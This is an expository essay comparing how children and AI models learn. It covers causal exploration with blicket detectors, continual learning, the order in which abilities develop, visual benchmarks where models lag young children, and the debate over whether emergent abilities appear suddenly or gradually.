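In *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), Gopnik illustrates the limits of present AI with three stories. One is about a digital child, one about a golem, and one about soup made from stones. Gopnik told the golem and soup stories in a talk reported by the John Templeton Foundation. In the soup folktale, travellers claim to make soup from stones, but the soup is good because villagers keep adding vegetables and chicken. She argued that what is good in language models likewise comes from the millions of people who wrote the text they are trained on. She therefore classes the models with libraries and printing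 as a cultural technology, a way of passing on what people already know. In the talk, Gopnik said that four-year-olds are very good at thinking of something new, adults are less good, and large models are "terrible".

When asked what would change her mind, Gopnik described a system that explores the outside world on its own and revises its beliefs based on what it finds. She said that would be more like the intelligence of a two-year-old. Her description is a much better test than a school grade because people can run it.

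### The machine that lights up

Developmental psychologists have a standard tool for studying such exploration, the blicket detector, which is a box that lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on top. Some boxes follow an "or" rule, so any one blicket is enough, while others follow an "and" rule and need two blickets together. Earlier studies found that young children learn the unusual "and" rule more readily than adults do.

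In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022) gave 85 children aged four and five a virtual detector with three objects. The experiment varied which of two rules the detector followed and what the children knew about the rules. Some children first watched demonstrations of two other machines that showed both rules at work, while others saw demonstrations that left the rules unclear. Each child then got a new machine with new objects and could experiment for as long as they liked.

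On average, the children made the box light up within 24 seconds, then kept experimenting for a few more minutes. Of those who had seen both rules, 71% ran enough tests to settle which objects were blickets, compared with 32% of the others. The researchers also worked out ideal strategies that always settled the question, the quickest of which took about three and a half tests on average. Children who had seen both rules tried more than five different combinations and still did not always settle the question.

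The children were slower than the ideal strategies, but those strategies considered only eleven possible ways the box could work, all supplied by the researchers. About two-thirds of the children also tried the same objects in a different order, and about one in six checked whether the box would light up with nothing on it. These tests are a waste of time for someone who already knows that order doesn't matter, but the children didn't know that, and people outside a laboratory aren't usually given a list of possible explanations.

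*Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022), a companion study, tested learning programs on a simplified version of the box. Reinforcement learning programs practised for up to 3 million steps and learned the arrangements they practised on. They did poorly on arrangements held back from training, perhaps because there were too few in training to learn a general lesson from. The comparison with children is uneven, since a four-year-old has years of experience with objects and these programs started with none. The study also tested two language models, GPT-3 and PaLM, but gave them the results of all the tests, so they had nothing to explore.

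Later language models have run their own tests. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding that such models reliably worked out "or" rules but failed on "and" rules, like adults and unlike young children. The most recent comparison, *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, including Gopnik, 2026), tested adults and six language models on a similar box with four objects. They had to name both the rule and the objects that worked.

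| Participant | Fully correct, "and" rule | Fully correct, "or" rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 34 of 51 | 48 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

GPT-5 beat the average adult on the harder rule and, when it succeeded, used slightly fewer tests, about 10.4 against 11.2. Samiei and colleagues stress that strong models still fall short of the top human participants, but they selected those six people for getting everything right. GPT-5's result also calls for caution, because its 24 trials were six arrangements repeated four times and the study included no children.

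Even so, "terrible" no longer describes how a good model investigates a small, well-defined box. GPT-5 chose experiments, looked at the results and changed its conclusions. But it had only four objects and a question someone else had set, which is still far from what a toddler does with a cat. Its weights also stayed the same from one machine to the next, so it kept nothing it had learned, whereas a child who has played with a blicket detector will know what to do with another one a week later.

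### What a released model does instead

A released model can learn within a conversation because each new word it produces depends on everything in the conversation so far. If a user explains a company's filing rules at the start, the model can apply them from then on. It can learn this way quickly, sometimes from one example. But it can only take a limited amount of text into account at once, and it doesn't retain what it learned after the conversation ends.

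Some products partly work around this by saving notes for later conversations. Notes work well for facts, such as which colleague approves invoices, but less well for skills that people can't easily put into words. A teenager who woke up each morning with no memory of driving, but with excellent notes from every previous lesson, would still be a bad driver. Unlike that teenager, a model often has the general skill already and only needs to be told how a particular workplace does things.

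The remaining method is retraining. Developers can collect records of a model's successes and failures, choose the useful ones, and train the next version on them. This changes the weights, and every user benefits. But the company decides when to retrain, and what one office teaches the model reaches the next version only if someone selects it. Many business customers don't allow their data to be used this way.

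A developer could in principle let each copy of a model update its weights after every working day. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights hold many pieces of knowledge, so an adjustment that stores a new fact can damage old ones. Developers avoid this in ordinary training by mixing all the material, which is impossible when experience arrives one day at a time.

Researchers have made progress on reducing how much a model forgets when it learns something new. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then checked how well it still answered general questions. Its score on those questions fell by 89% when they adjusted all the weights, and by 71% when they used a common method that trains only a small add-on. Their own method gives the model a large table of memory slots and changes only the few that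 matter most for the new fact. With this method, the model learned just as much and its score on the general questions fell by 11%.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), by Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, describes a method closer to what a student does. A small model read a passage, wrote its own study notes and trained on them, and the researchers rewarded it for notes that led to better answers later. It then answered 47% of questions correctly without access to the passage, compared with 33.5% when it had trained on the passage alone. But it gradually forgot earlier passages as it studied new ones. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld and colleagues gave a model a worked example and used it to teach a copy of itself that hadn't been given the example. A single model learned several skills in a row this way without getting worse at the earlier ones.

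These results weaken the claim that neural networks can't keep learning without losing much of what they already know. But the experiments taught far less than a job does. Each covered a limited set of facts or skills that the researchers had chosen, whereas a new employee spends months picking up things nobody thought to list. A model that forgets 11% of its general knowledge with each batch would also have lost much of that knowledge by the end of a year.

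### Does it need to learn like a person?

Andrej Karpathy, another co-founder of OpenAI, rejects the comparison with people and animals. In October 2025 he argued, in a post and in his own interview with Patel, that developers are building something more like ghosts than animals. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has built most of what it needs into its brain, whereas a language model gets its starting abilities by imitating text that people have put on the internet. Karpathy calls pre-training a "crappy" version of evolution that is practical with present technology. Sutskever sees no analogue to pre-training, but Karpathy sees a rough one in the history of the species, rather than in childhood.

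Karpathy and Sutskever agree that models lack continual learning. Karpathy listed this among the reasons AI agents couldn't yet work like an employee or an intern, and he expected fixing all of them to take about a decade. He also allowed that AI models, which he calls "ghosts", may be to animals as planes are to birds. Planes carry more than any bird without flapping their wings, and models might likewise surpass animals at some tasks without learning as animals do.

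The best argument against waiting for a machine that learns like a teenager is that copies of a model can pool their experience. Suppose a model needs a thousand times as many examples as a person to learn a task. If a thousand copies do the task in different offices and the developer trains the next version on all their records, the model gets its examples in the time the person needs to get theirs. Every copy then has the skill, including those that never did the task, while each new human employee has to learn it from the beginning. Patel similarly told Sutskever that a model that merged what its copies had learned could end up able to do every job, even if no single copy was an exceptional learner.

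The record so far favours this view, at least for the abilities that people measure. Each model's weights stayed fixed after release, but the time horizon still grew from minutes to hours because developers kept releasing new models. Sutskever predicted that the current approach would go some distance and then "peter out", and a year later the measurements show no sign of it. However, his prediction allows for much of this progress, since he also expected the models to keep improving and to earn a lot of money.

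Pooling experience across copies of a model works when many copies face the same problem. Thousands of offices process refunds, so even a model that learns slowly can collect plenty of examples quickly, and its successor will be good at refunds everywhere. Pooling doesn't help with a problem found at only one company, such as an old billing system that fails at the end of each month for reasons only three employees know. Copies elsewhere learn nothing about that system, and the one copy that works there may see the failure twelve times a year. A person can learn a lot from twelve failures, but whether a model does depends on whether someone can write the lesson down in notes that a model with no other memory of the system can use.

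## Do models gain abilities in the same order as children?

Children gain abilities in a fairly fixed order, so a hard ability is good evidence of the easier ones that usually come before it. A teacher who sees a nine-year-old do long division, for example, doesn't check whether the child can count. If models followed the same order, a forecaster could use a textbook on child development to predict a model's next ability.

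Children gain abilities in a particular order for reasons that only partly apply to models. Some skills require others, as long division requires subtraction. Schools teach subjects in a sequence. A child's body also limits what the child can practise, so a baby spends months looking and grabbing before saying a word. A language model has no body, and it usually trains on easy and hard material mixed together, including nursery rhymes, tax law and graduate textbooks. It would probably follow the child's order where one skill requires another, or where the easier skill is also more common in the training text. There is no obvious reason for the two orders to match elsewhere.

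### Grammar and first words

The clearest case of a shared order comes from grammar. In *Language acquisition*, Evanson, Lakretz and King (2023) trained 48 small models with the GPT-2 design on Wikipedia articles, starting each from different random weights. Every 100 training steps, they tested each model on 96 linguistic skills. As in the BabyLM grammar tests, a model scored a point each time it gave the correct sentence in a pair the higher probability.

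By the end of training, all 48 models did better than guessing on 64 of the skills, and they learned those skills in much the same order. For each model, the researchers ranked the skills by when the model reached 90% of its final accuracy on them, then compared the rankings. The average correlation between two models was 0.74, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

However, the models learned the skills in parallel, and some skills improved faster than others. About 95% of the skills, including most of those that took longest, began to improve within the first 300 steps. Halfway through training, such a model is fairly good at easy sentences and has a little skill with hard ones, unlike a pupil who has finished the first unit of a course and not started the second.

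Evanson and colleagues compared the models with 54 Hebrew-speaking children aged 18 months to almost six years, using data from an earlier study. Its researchers had recorded the children talking at home and counted a sentence structure as learned if it appeared in the recording. They found that children learn in three stages, first producing simple sentences such as "The boy sang", then questions with words like "what", and then sentences with another clause inside them, such as "The boy that I saw sang". The models' tests checked whether the verb agreed with its subject, and only one structure from each stage closely matched a test. On those three structures, 46 of the 48 models followed the children's order.

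Three skills can be learned in six orders, so about eight of the 48 models would have matched the children's order by chance if every order were equally likely. Although 46 matched, the models shared a design and were trained on the same text, so these matches are much closer to one independent finding than to 46.

The match is also weaker than it looks for the hardest structure. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", both nouns are singular, so a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun gets the right answer without following the grammar. The same model would fail on "The cat of the ladies is hungry". When the researchers looked only at sentences like this, the models did no better than guessing on the structure from the children's third stage. A much larger GPT-2, trained on about 200 times as much text, scored above 75% on them.

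The order also depends on what counts as having learned a skill. In the comparison with children, a skill counted as learned once a model's accuracy passed 55%. When the measure was instead the time taken to reach 90% of final accuracy, verb agreement in simple sentences was one of the last skills the models learned. The researchers suspect a flaw in that measure, because a skill that never improves much can reach 90% of its final level early by chance. They are probably right, but the shared part of the order is then based on three skills and one choice of threshold.

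Simple sentences may come first because they are simpler or because they are more common, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. This matters for forecasting because, if frequency sets the order, a model should learn early whatever people write about a lot, even if children learn it late.

In a 2022 study, Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen followed how language models learned some 600 words from a standard checklist of toddlers' vocabulary. The order in which the models learned the words depended far more on word frequency than it does in children. Whether a word names something concrete also affected models and children quite differently, which makes sense, since toddlers can handle objects and text models can't. However, Evanson and colleagues cite work by Marvin Lavechin and others in which models trained on recorded speech learned sounds and words along a path similar to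 children's. Models may therefore learn in a more childlike order when their input is more like a baby's, at least for speech.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was comparatively easy to get computers to perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but difficult or impossible to give them "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". People now call this Moravec's paradox. If he was right, machines don't gain abilities in the same order as children, because they can match adults at some tasks while still lacking basic skills that a one-year-old has.

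Moravec's explanation was that animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made them extremely good at both. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are not very good at it and find it hard. Finding a cup on a cluttered kitchen table feels easier than analyzing a chess position, but it takes far more computation, most of which people never notice.

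He was writing about programs that engineers built mostly by hand, and part of his observation is now out of date. Programs that learn from examples now transcribe speech and recognise objects in photographs very well. Since about 2023, developers have released multimodal models, which take images as well as text, so researchers can test them on picture tasks that children do.

### Children's tasks for multimodal models

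*KiVA* (Yiu, Qraitem, Gopnik and colleagues, 2024) tested 42 children aged three to five, 250 adults and four models on simple visual analogies. The strongest model was OpenAI's o1. In each analogy, a picture shows an everyday object before and after a change. The object may turn red, double in size, rotate or flip, or one or two more copies of it may appear. The participant says what sort of thing changed, then how it changed, and finally picks which of three pictures shows the same change happening to a new object.

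Three of the models beat the children at naming a change of colour or rotation. But the models, unlike the children, got worse from each step to the next. On the last step, even o1 did worse than the children with changes in number and reflections. The models still failed at this step when the researchers told them the correct rule, so working out the rule wasn't their only difficulty.

*KiVA* also contains some evidence for a shared order. Children tended to make more errors, and adults to take longer, on the tasks where o1 made more errors. A forecaster could therefore get a rough ranking of difficulty from people. But that ranking would not have shown how much o1's performance varied between kinds of change. Children did about equally well on all five kinds, with slightly more trouble on rotation, while o1 was good at colour and poor at number.

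In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested far more models (230) on 1,503 questions about twelve basic abilities. They sorted the abilities by the psychologist Jean Piaget's developmental stages, from infancy to adolescence. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for people and three of the models.

| Ability | Stage assigned | People | GPT-4o | o1 | QVQ-72B |
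|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | infancy | 88 | 53 | 57 | 53 |
| Seeing what others see | middle childhood | 92 | 43 | 55 | 83 |
| Everyday physics | middle childhood | 92 | 59 | 75 | 59 |
| Seeing what others want | adolescence | 82 | 85 | 88 | 31 |
| Using tools | adolescence | 92 | 97 | 98 | 95 |

Across the 230 models, scores were generally higher on the abilities Piaget placed later. Bigger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped significantly less on seven of the nine early ones, and bigger models were worse at working out what others see. A model's scores on several of the early abilities also did little to predict its scores on the late ones, whereas in a child one would expect the early abilities to support the later ones.

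This looks like the reverse of the order in children, but some of the labels are doubtful. Toddlers can often tell what another person wants, and they use spoons, so these abilities appear before adolescence. The test for hidden objects includes videos of a ball under shuffled cups, which is harder than anything researchers ask of a four-month-old. The human participants, who were adults recruited online, got 12% of those questions wrong. The study didn't test any children, so its order for children comes from Piaget's theory.

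QVQ-72B, an open model, did well at working out what others see and badly at working out what they want, the opposite of o1. Several other open models in the study had a similar profile. The models therefore share neither the child's order nor its reverse.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested children and adults with questions about pictures that rely as little as possible on language. The full test has 388 questions, with tasks such as finding the odd one out among nearly identical shapes, following a line through a tangle, counting the blocks in a stack and continuing a pattern. Twenty children at each of the ages 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version in one class period, and 16 adults took the full test.

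The adults averaged 94.1%, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 49.7% and GPT-5.2 34.4%. Claude Opus 4.5, which METR estimates has a 50% chance of finishing a five-hour software task, scored 14.2%. The adults always counted the blocks in a stack correctly, while the best model did so about a fifth of the time. Most of the models scored below the average three-year-old on the short version of the test. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

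These ages are rough, because 20 percentage points on a 20-question test is only four questions and all the children came from one school. The test's name is also misleading, because some of the full set is hard for adults, who scored only 78% on working out how a cube unfolds. But no plausible correction would account for the difference between 94% and 14%. A person who could do five hours of professional programming but couldn't follow a line across a page would be very unusual.

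### Jaggedness and its causes

These results are a case of jaggedness, in which a model is expert at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. People's skills are uneven too, but a mathematician who cooks badly can still count. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives a simpler example of jaggedness in *Jagged Intelligence*, her 2026 essay in The Yale Review.

She cites a study by researchers at Apple, who added irrelevant details to simple arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. The answer is 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. All the models tested in 2025 did substantially worse on problems with such details. The details seem to have made it a different problem for the models, while a child who can do the sum would at most be distracted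 by them.

One likely cause is the training data, which includes many proofs and programs but few statements that a cup hidden behind a jug is still there. Mitchell says models struggle with tasks that differ enough from their training data. For example, GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. A task is therefore easy for a model partly because people have often written about similar tasks, which can be more true of research mathematics than of keeping track of objects on a kitchen table.

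Automatic scoring probably matters too. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can check a numerical answer or run software in seconds, but it can't easily check whether a sales call went well. Developers can therefore give a model millions of scored attempts at mathematics but far fewer at selling. This fits METR's finding that models lag on work that requires judgement. But automatic scoring doesn't explain why models count badly. A program can draw seventeen circles and check the model's count against that number, so scored practice at counting is very easy to produce. Developers may have had better commercial reasons to work on code.

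On one influential view, evolution equips babies with basic systems for keeping track of objects, space, number and other agents. Models start without these systems, and Li and colleagues suggest that they never fully make up for the lack. To test this, they paired 45 of their questions with altered versions in which the same question had the opposite answer. Many models got one version right and failed the other, which suggests that they were relying on familiar patterns.

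Evolution explains well why babies find some things easy, but it predicts models' weaknesses only loosely. Recognising objects is a very old ability, and models do it well. Exact counting isn't inborn. Babies have a rough sense of quantity, but children learn to count objects properly only at around three or four, after a lot of practice with adults. If models' weaknesses came only from a lack of inborn knowledge, they should find recognising objects harder than counting them, but they tend to find counting harder.

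Some gaps come from how the model processes images. It cuts an image into tiles and turns each tile into a list of numbers. In *ResVision* (2026), the AllSpark Team drew strips of 6 to 20 objects spread across ten tiles and asked a version of the Qwen 3.8 model to count them. The model was right at least 93% of the time with six or eight objects, 27% with ten, and never with twelve or more. The team then trained a very simple program to read the count from the numbers the model had computed for the image. That program was right every time, so the information had reached the model, but the model couldn't use it.

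Having more than one object per tile has no counterpart in a child's development, and engineers can work around it. The team's method enlarges detailed images and lets the model zoom in while keeping the whole picture in view. In the team's own evaluation, this raised the average score of four models on 29 tests from about 72% to 76%. The gain is modest, so there must be more to the problem than image size.

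Chen and colleagues think models struggle because they turn a picture into words before reasoning about it, and a description of a tangled line doesn't preserve its path. If that were the main problem, a model that draws its answer should do better. The best image generator they tried scored 18% on a version of the test adapted for drawing, and none of the three generators solved any of the mazes. Scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable, and drawing a path neatly is itself difficult, but these results still count somewhat against the explanation.

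### Graduate mathematics and counting

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems. Suppose a shop owner wants to know whether the model can count the jars on a shelf from a photograph.

If the applicant were a person with that score, the owner wouldn't need to ask whether they could count jars on a shelf. Everyone who does graduate mathematics learned to count first, and has been looking at shelves since infancy. The owner could infer the simpler skill because of how people learn mathematics, even though graduate mathematics itself may not involve counting objects.

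Astra learned it differently from a child, so the inference is unsupported. On the counting questions in *HumanSightBench*, a visual perception test published in November 2026, Astra scored 27.5%, the best result of the eight models listed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from earlier that year, scored 10.7%.

These questions are evidently hard. *Learning to Look Beyond Screens* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.4% on the counting part of another test, PerceptionBench. So "Can it count?" has no single answer, and Astra may well manage a tidy shelf with six jars on it. The mathematics score can't replace a direct check, so the owner should spend an afternoon photographing fifty shelves, counting the jars, and comparing those counts with Astra's.

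For the same reason, a model's failure at something young children can do doesn't show that advanced abilities are far off. A person who couldn't count the blocks in a stack couldn't do research mathematics. Somebody who read in January 2026 that most leading models did worse on visual tasks than a three-year-old might have concluded that serious mathematics was decades away, but OpenAI reported Astra's result eight months later.

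### Do later models fill the gaps?

People who expect fast progress reasonably reply that, although the order is odd, each new model avoids some of the embarrassing failures of earlier ones, so a forecaster can ignore these failures and watch the overall trend. The scores of successive OpenAI models on the same tests mostly support this. The Blind-Spots-Bench figures come from *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), a collection of tasks that models tend to get wrong.

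| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind-Spots-Bench, weakest of three groups of tasks | GPT-5: 42% | GPT-5.5: 56% |
| PerceptionBench, counting | GPT-5.5: 56% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 62% |
| HumanSightBench, counting | GPT-5.6 Sol: 11% | GPT-6 Astra: 28% |
| HumanSightBench, recognising contours | GPT-5.6 Sol: 25% | GPT-6 Astra: 69% |
| HumanSightBench, mirror images | GPT-5.6 Sol: 50% | GPT-6 Astra: 80% |

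Scores rise in every row, some by a very large amount. The results in *KiVA* and those of Li and colleagues are older than any of these models, so they are out of date as a description of what AI can do now. Reflection was one of o1's weak points, but Astra gets four out of five questions about mirror images right.

The gaps are closing at very different speeds, though. From Sol to Astra, the score on contours rose by 44 points and the score on counting by 17. A newer release can also do worse on some tasks. GPT-5.5 scored slightly lower than GPT-5.4 on the weakest group of Blind-Spots tasks, while improving on the other two groups. Increasing size alone doesn't reliably help either. In one family of Qwen models that Chen and colleagues compared, the largest got 22% on their test, but the smallest did slightly better than one twice its size.

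Learning a missing skill later also doesn't change the order in which models gained their abilities. If a 2027 model counts perfectly, OpenAI's models will still have done research mathematics first. A forecaster who relied on children's order would have been wrong for the whole period in between, when people were deciding what to use the models for.

Tables like this one also have a selection effect, because they cover weaknesses that somebody has noticed and turned into a test, which developers can then work on directly. A fast decline in known failures is good evidence that the next model will do better on the same tests, but much weaker evidence about failures nobody has looked for. Adults rarely have to look for such gaps in children, because a child who has reached one level has nearly always passed through the ones below. Models can lack simple abilities despite having advanced ones,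 so someone had to think of testing whether a system that can program for hours can also follow a line through a tangle.

When several models have been scored on a known weakness, a forecaster can extrapolate from those scores, as METR does with time horizons. Based on the figures above, recognising contours looks likely to stop being a problem soon. Counting in difficult pictures could take longer, but two scores from one family of models are too few to estimate how long.

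## Do abilities arrive in stages or gradually?

A forecaster who extrapolates from a model's last two scores assumes that the ability will keep improving gradually. If abilities arrive in stages instead, the next model could score about the same or suddenly get nearly everything right. Psychologists disagree about how far children develop in stages, so a forecaster can't simply infer sudden changes from the comparison with childhood, even though many people think children develop that way.

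### Piaget's stages and Siegler's strategies

Jean Piaget divided childhood into four stages. Until about two, children understand the world by moving and handling things. From two to seven they use words and images but are easily misled by appearances. From seven to eleven they reason logically about concrete things, and after that about abstract and hypothetical ones. He thought a child's abilities at each stage shared a single underlying structure, and that every child went through the stages in the same order.

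In Piaget's best-known test, an adult pours water from a wide glass into a tall, narrow one. A five-year-old usually says there is now more water, while an eight-year-old says the amount is the same. He thought the older child had gained a general logical structure that should also work for other quantities.

Children don't gain all the abilities in one of Piaget's stages at once. They typically understand that spreading out a row of coins leaves their number unchanged well before they understand that reshaping a ball of clay leaves its weight unchanged. Piaget knew about such delays, but they fit badly with the idea that a stage's abilities share one mental organisation. Later researchers found that younger children often succeed when the task is simpler. Babies who don't yet search for a hidden toy will look longer at events that would be possible only if the toy had vanished, although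 psychologists dispute what the looking means. Piaget's successors mostly kept some kind of stage but let children progress at different speeds in different subjects.

Robert Siegler studied how children add small numbers and found that a child usually has several strategies at once. To add 3 and 9, a six-year-old may count out both numbers on her fingers, start at 9 and count up 3, or remember the answer. She may use one strategy today and another tomorrow for the same sum. Over months she counts less often and remembers more often, without switching suddenly from one to the other.

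Average times can hide a child's use of more than one method. Suppose a child does sums either by counting, which takes her ten seconds, or by remembering the answer, which takes two. If she goes from remembering half the time to three-quarters of the time, her average falls from six seconds to four. A researcher who saw only the averages might conclude that she had become faster at a single method, when both methods take as long as before and only the proportion of answers she remembers has gradually changed.

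In Evanson's grammar study, the language models' skills improved in parallel at different speeds, which fits Siegler's account of child development better than Piaget's. But other researchers have reported abilities that appear quite suddenly.

### Abilities that small models lack

In AI research, the closest thing to a new stage is an emergent ability. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines this as an ability that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays close to random guessing until models reach a certain scale, then rises well above chance, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the rise.

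"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" includes results from a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models trained with fewer than about 2 × 10²² operations scored close to zero, and scores rose sharply above that level. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 10²³ operations. On MMLU, models trained with around 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ did much better.

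Flat scores on the Word in Context test were also a misleading sign that more scale wouldn't help. In this test, a model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when it was shown one example, and its developers suggested that the design or the training objective might be at fault. Google's PaLM kept the same general design, used about eight times as much training compute, and beat chance.

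Some techniques also help only large models. Asking a model to write out its reasoning before answering improved its results on mathematical word problems only if it had been trained with more than about 10²³ operations. This resembles the old idea that a lesson is wasted on a child who isn't ready for it. But Wei and colleagues note that better training data may lower these thresholds.

### Ten steps that all have to be right

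Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring rule. Suppose a task has ten steps and a mistake in any of them spoils the result. If the steps succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing the task is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of steps right | Chance of getting all ten right |
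|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.6% |
| 0.7 | 7 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

If a task requires ten correct steps in a row, a model that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 accuracy per step has made good progress, but its score on the whole task hardly rises. Going from 0.8 to 0.95 is a smaller improvement per step, but it raises the score from 11% to 60%. A small test makes the early progress even harder to see. With a hundred questions, a model with 0.6 accuracy per step would get none right more than half the time, and the tester might report that it lacked the ability.

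Schaeffer and colleagues express this with a formula. Suppose a model's prediction error per token falls smoothly as the number of weights N grows, following (N/c)^α, where c and α are constants and α is negative. The chance of getting one token right is then exp(−(N/c)^α), and the chance of getting an answer of L tokens entirely right is about:

accuracy ≈ exp(−L × (N/c)^α)

Nothing in this formula jumps, but for long answers the accuracy stays near zero over a wide range of sizes and then climbs steeply.

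"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" argues that "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly as models grow, can result from how tests are scored. The researchers checked this on four GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. Performance on the longer sums improved suddenly with model size when they counted only perfect answers, but gradually when they counted wrong digits in the same answers. With more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. In a large collection of published tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, exact match and all-or-nothing multiple choice. The researchers also made simple image networks seem to gain an ability suddenly by choosing a strict enough score.

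Exact match is still a reasonable score. Somebody paying an invoice needs every digit to be right, so a model that goes from 11% to 60% has become far more useful to them. A forecaster who measures the separate steps may be able to predict this sudden change in usefulness.

### Jumps that remain under smoother scores

Counting correct digits can also mislead. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724. Only one digit is wrong, but the answer is off by 7,000. A model's digit score may therefore rise because it produces more plausible-looking numbers, even if it isn't learning to add.

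Some jumps also remain when the score gives partial credit. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues, who trained models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights and tested them throughout training. Scores on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam stayed near guessing until the pre-training loss, the model's average error at predicting text, fell below a certain value. Performance then rose abruptly, even when the researchers scored the probability the model gave the right option. The threshold was about the same for models of different sizes, which suggests that forecasters should track the loss rather than the size.

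Models with the same loss don't always have the same abilities, at least when their training data differs. Elhady and colleagues continued training a Llama 2 model on Basque, once with Basque text alone and once with some English mixed in. The two versions became almost equally good at predicting Basque text, but only the version trained with English improved suddenly on exam questions, gaining eight points within 2,000 training steps. The other had lost most of its ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt.

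This ability to use examples may also explain some of the earlier jumps. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) discusses Lu and colleagues' argument that supposedly new abilities combine memory, knowledge of language and the use of examples. Lu's team tested models on 22 tasks without examples, and the models did little better than guessing on all but two. Those models are now old, and Berti and colleagues doubt that the result still applies to recent ones.

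Sun and Wang compared thousands of public models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them. That doesn't rule out jumps within one family of models, because families that jump at different sizes would produce a fairly smooth average.

In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proposes a stricter standard of evidence, under which a claimed jump should persist when researchers change the scoring rule, the prompt or the subset of questions, and they should also find a mechanism inside the model that explains it. Wei and colleagues listed 137 emergent abilities, and Berti and colleagues say researchers haven't checked most of them for such a mechanism. Forecasters need less evidence, because what matters to them is whether anyone could have predicted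 the ability.

### Two hundred runs of the same model

Both sides of this dispute usually compare one trained model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

In one experiment, researchers trained models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes the results fell into two groups, with some training runs generalising well to the longer numbers and others failing badly. As the models got bigger, the share of successful runs grew gradually. Someone who trained only one model at each size could have seen a sudden jump or a fairly steady improvement, depending on luck.

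The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule alone had not created them. To test something closer to a real language model, they then reset the last part of a Qwen model with half a billion weights in 80 different ways and trained each version on news text mixed with MMLU questions. When 5% of the data was MMLU, nearly all the versions scored close to zero because they didn't learn the answer format. At 10% they split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored roughly at chance or better.

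There was also a real threshold. Single-layer models never learned to add longer numbers, however wide the researchers made them, and successful runs first appeared at three layers. But the typical run succeeded only at larger sizes, so an ability can become possible well below the size at which most people would first see it.

I find this the most convincing account of the dispute, and it is close to what Siegler found in children. The proportion of runs that have learned the method changes gradually, even though each run has either learned it or not. It's less clear how far the result applies to the largest models, since nobody can afford to train two hundred copies of one to find out. The forecast for the next one therefore has to be a probability.

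### Transitions within a training run

Researchers can also follow one model throughout its training, which is closer to following one child. The best-studied transition is the formation of induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues described in 2022. An attention head is a part of a language model that retrieves information from earlier text. If a story has mentioned "Priya Raman" once and "Priya" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Priya" and makes the word that followed it, "Raman", more likely to come next. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that records what came before each word. Once both work, the model gets noticeably better at using earlier text.

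In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for stages without deciding in advance which abilities to test. They used the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely the model's weights have to be set. Among weight settings close to the model's own, the share whose loss is within a small amount ε of the lowest loss among them shrinks roughly as ε^λ. Making ε ten times smaller leaves about a tenth of those settings if λ is 1, and about a hundredth if λ is 2. The researchers estimated λ throughout training and marked a boundary between stages wherever it levelled off.

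They then checked what a small language model, with two layers and about three million weights, had learned between the boundaries.

| Training steps | Main change |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Learns which token tends to follow which |
| 900 to 6,500 | Learns common sequences of three or four tokens and starts using their position |
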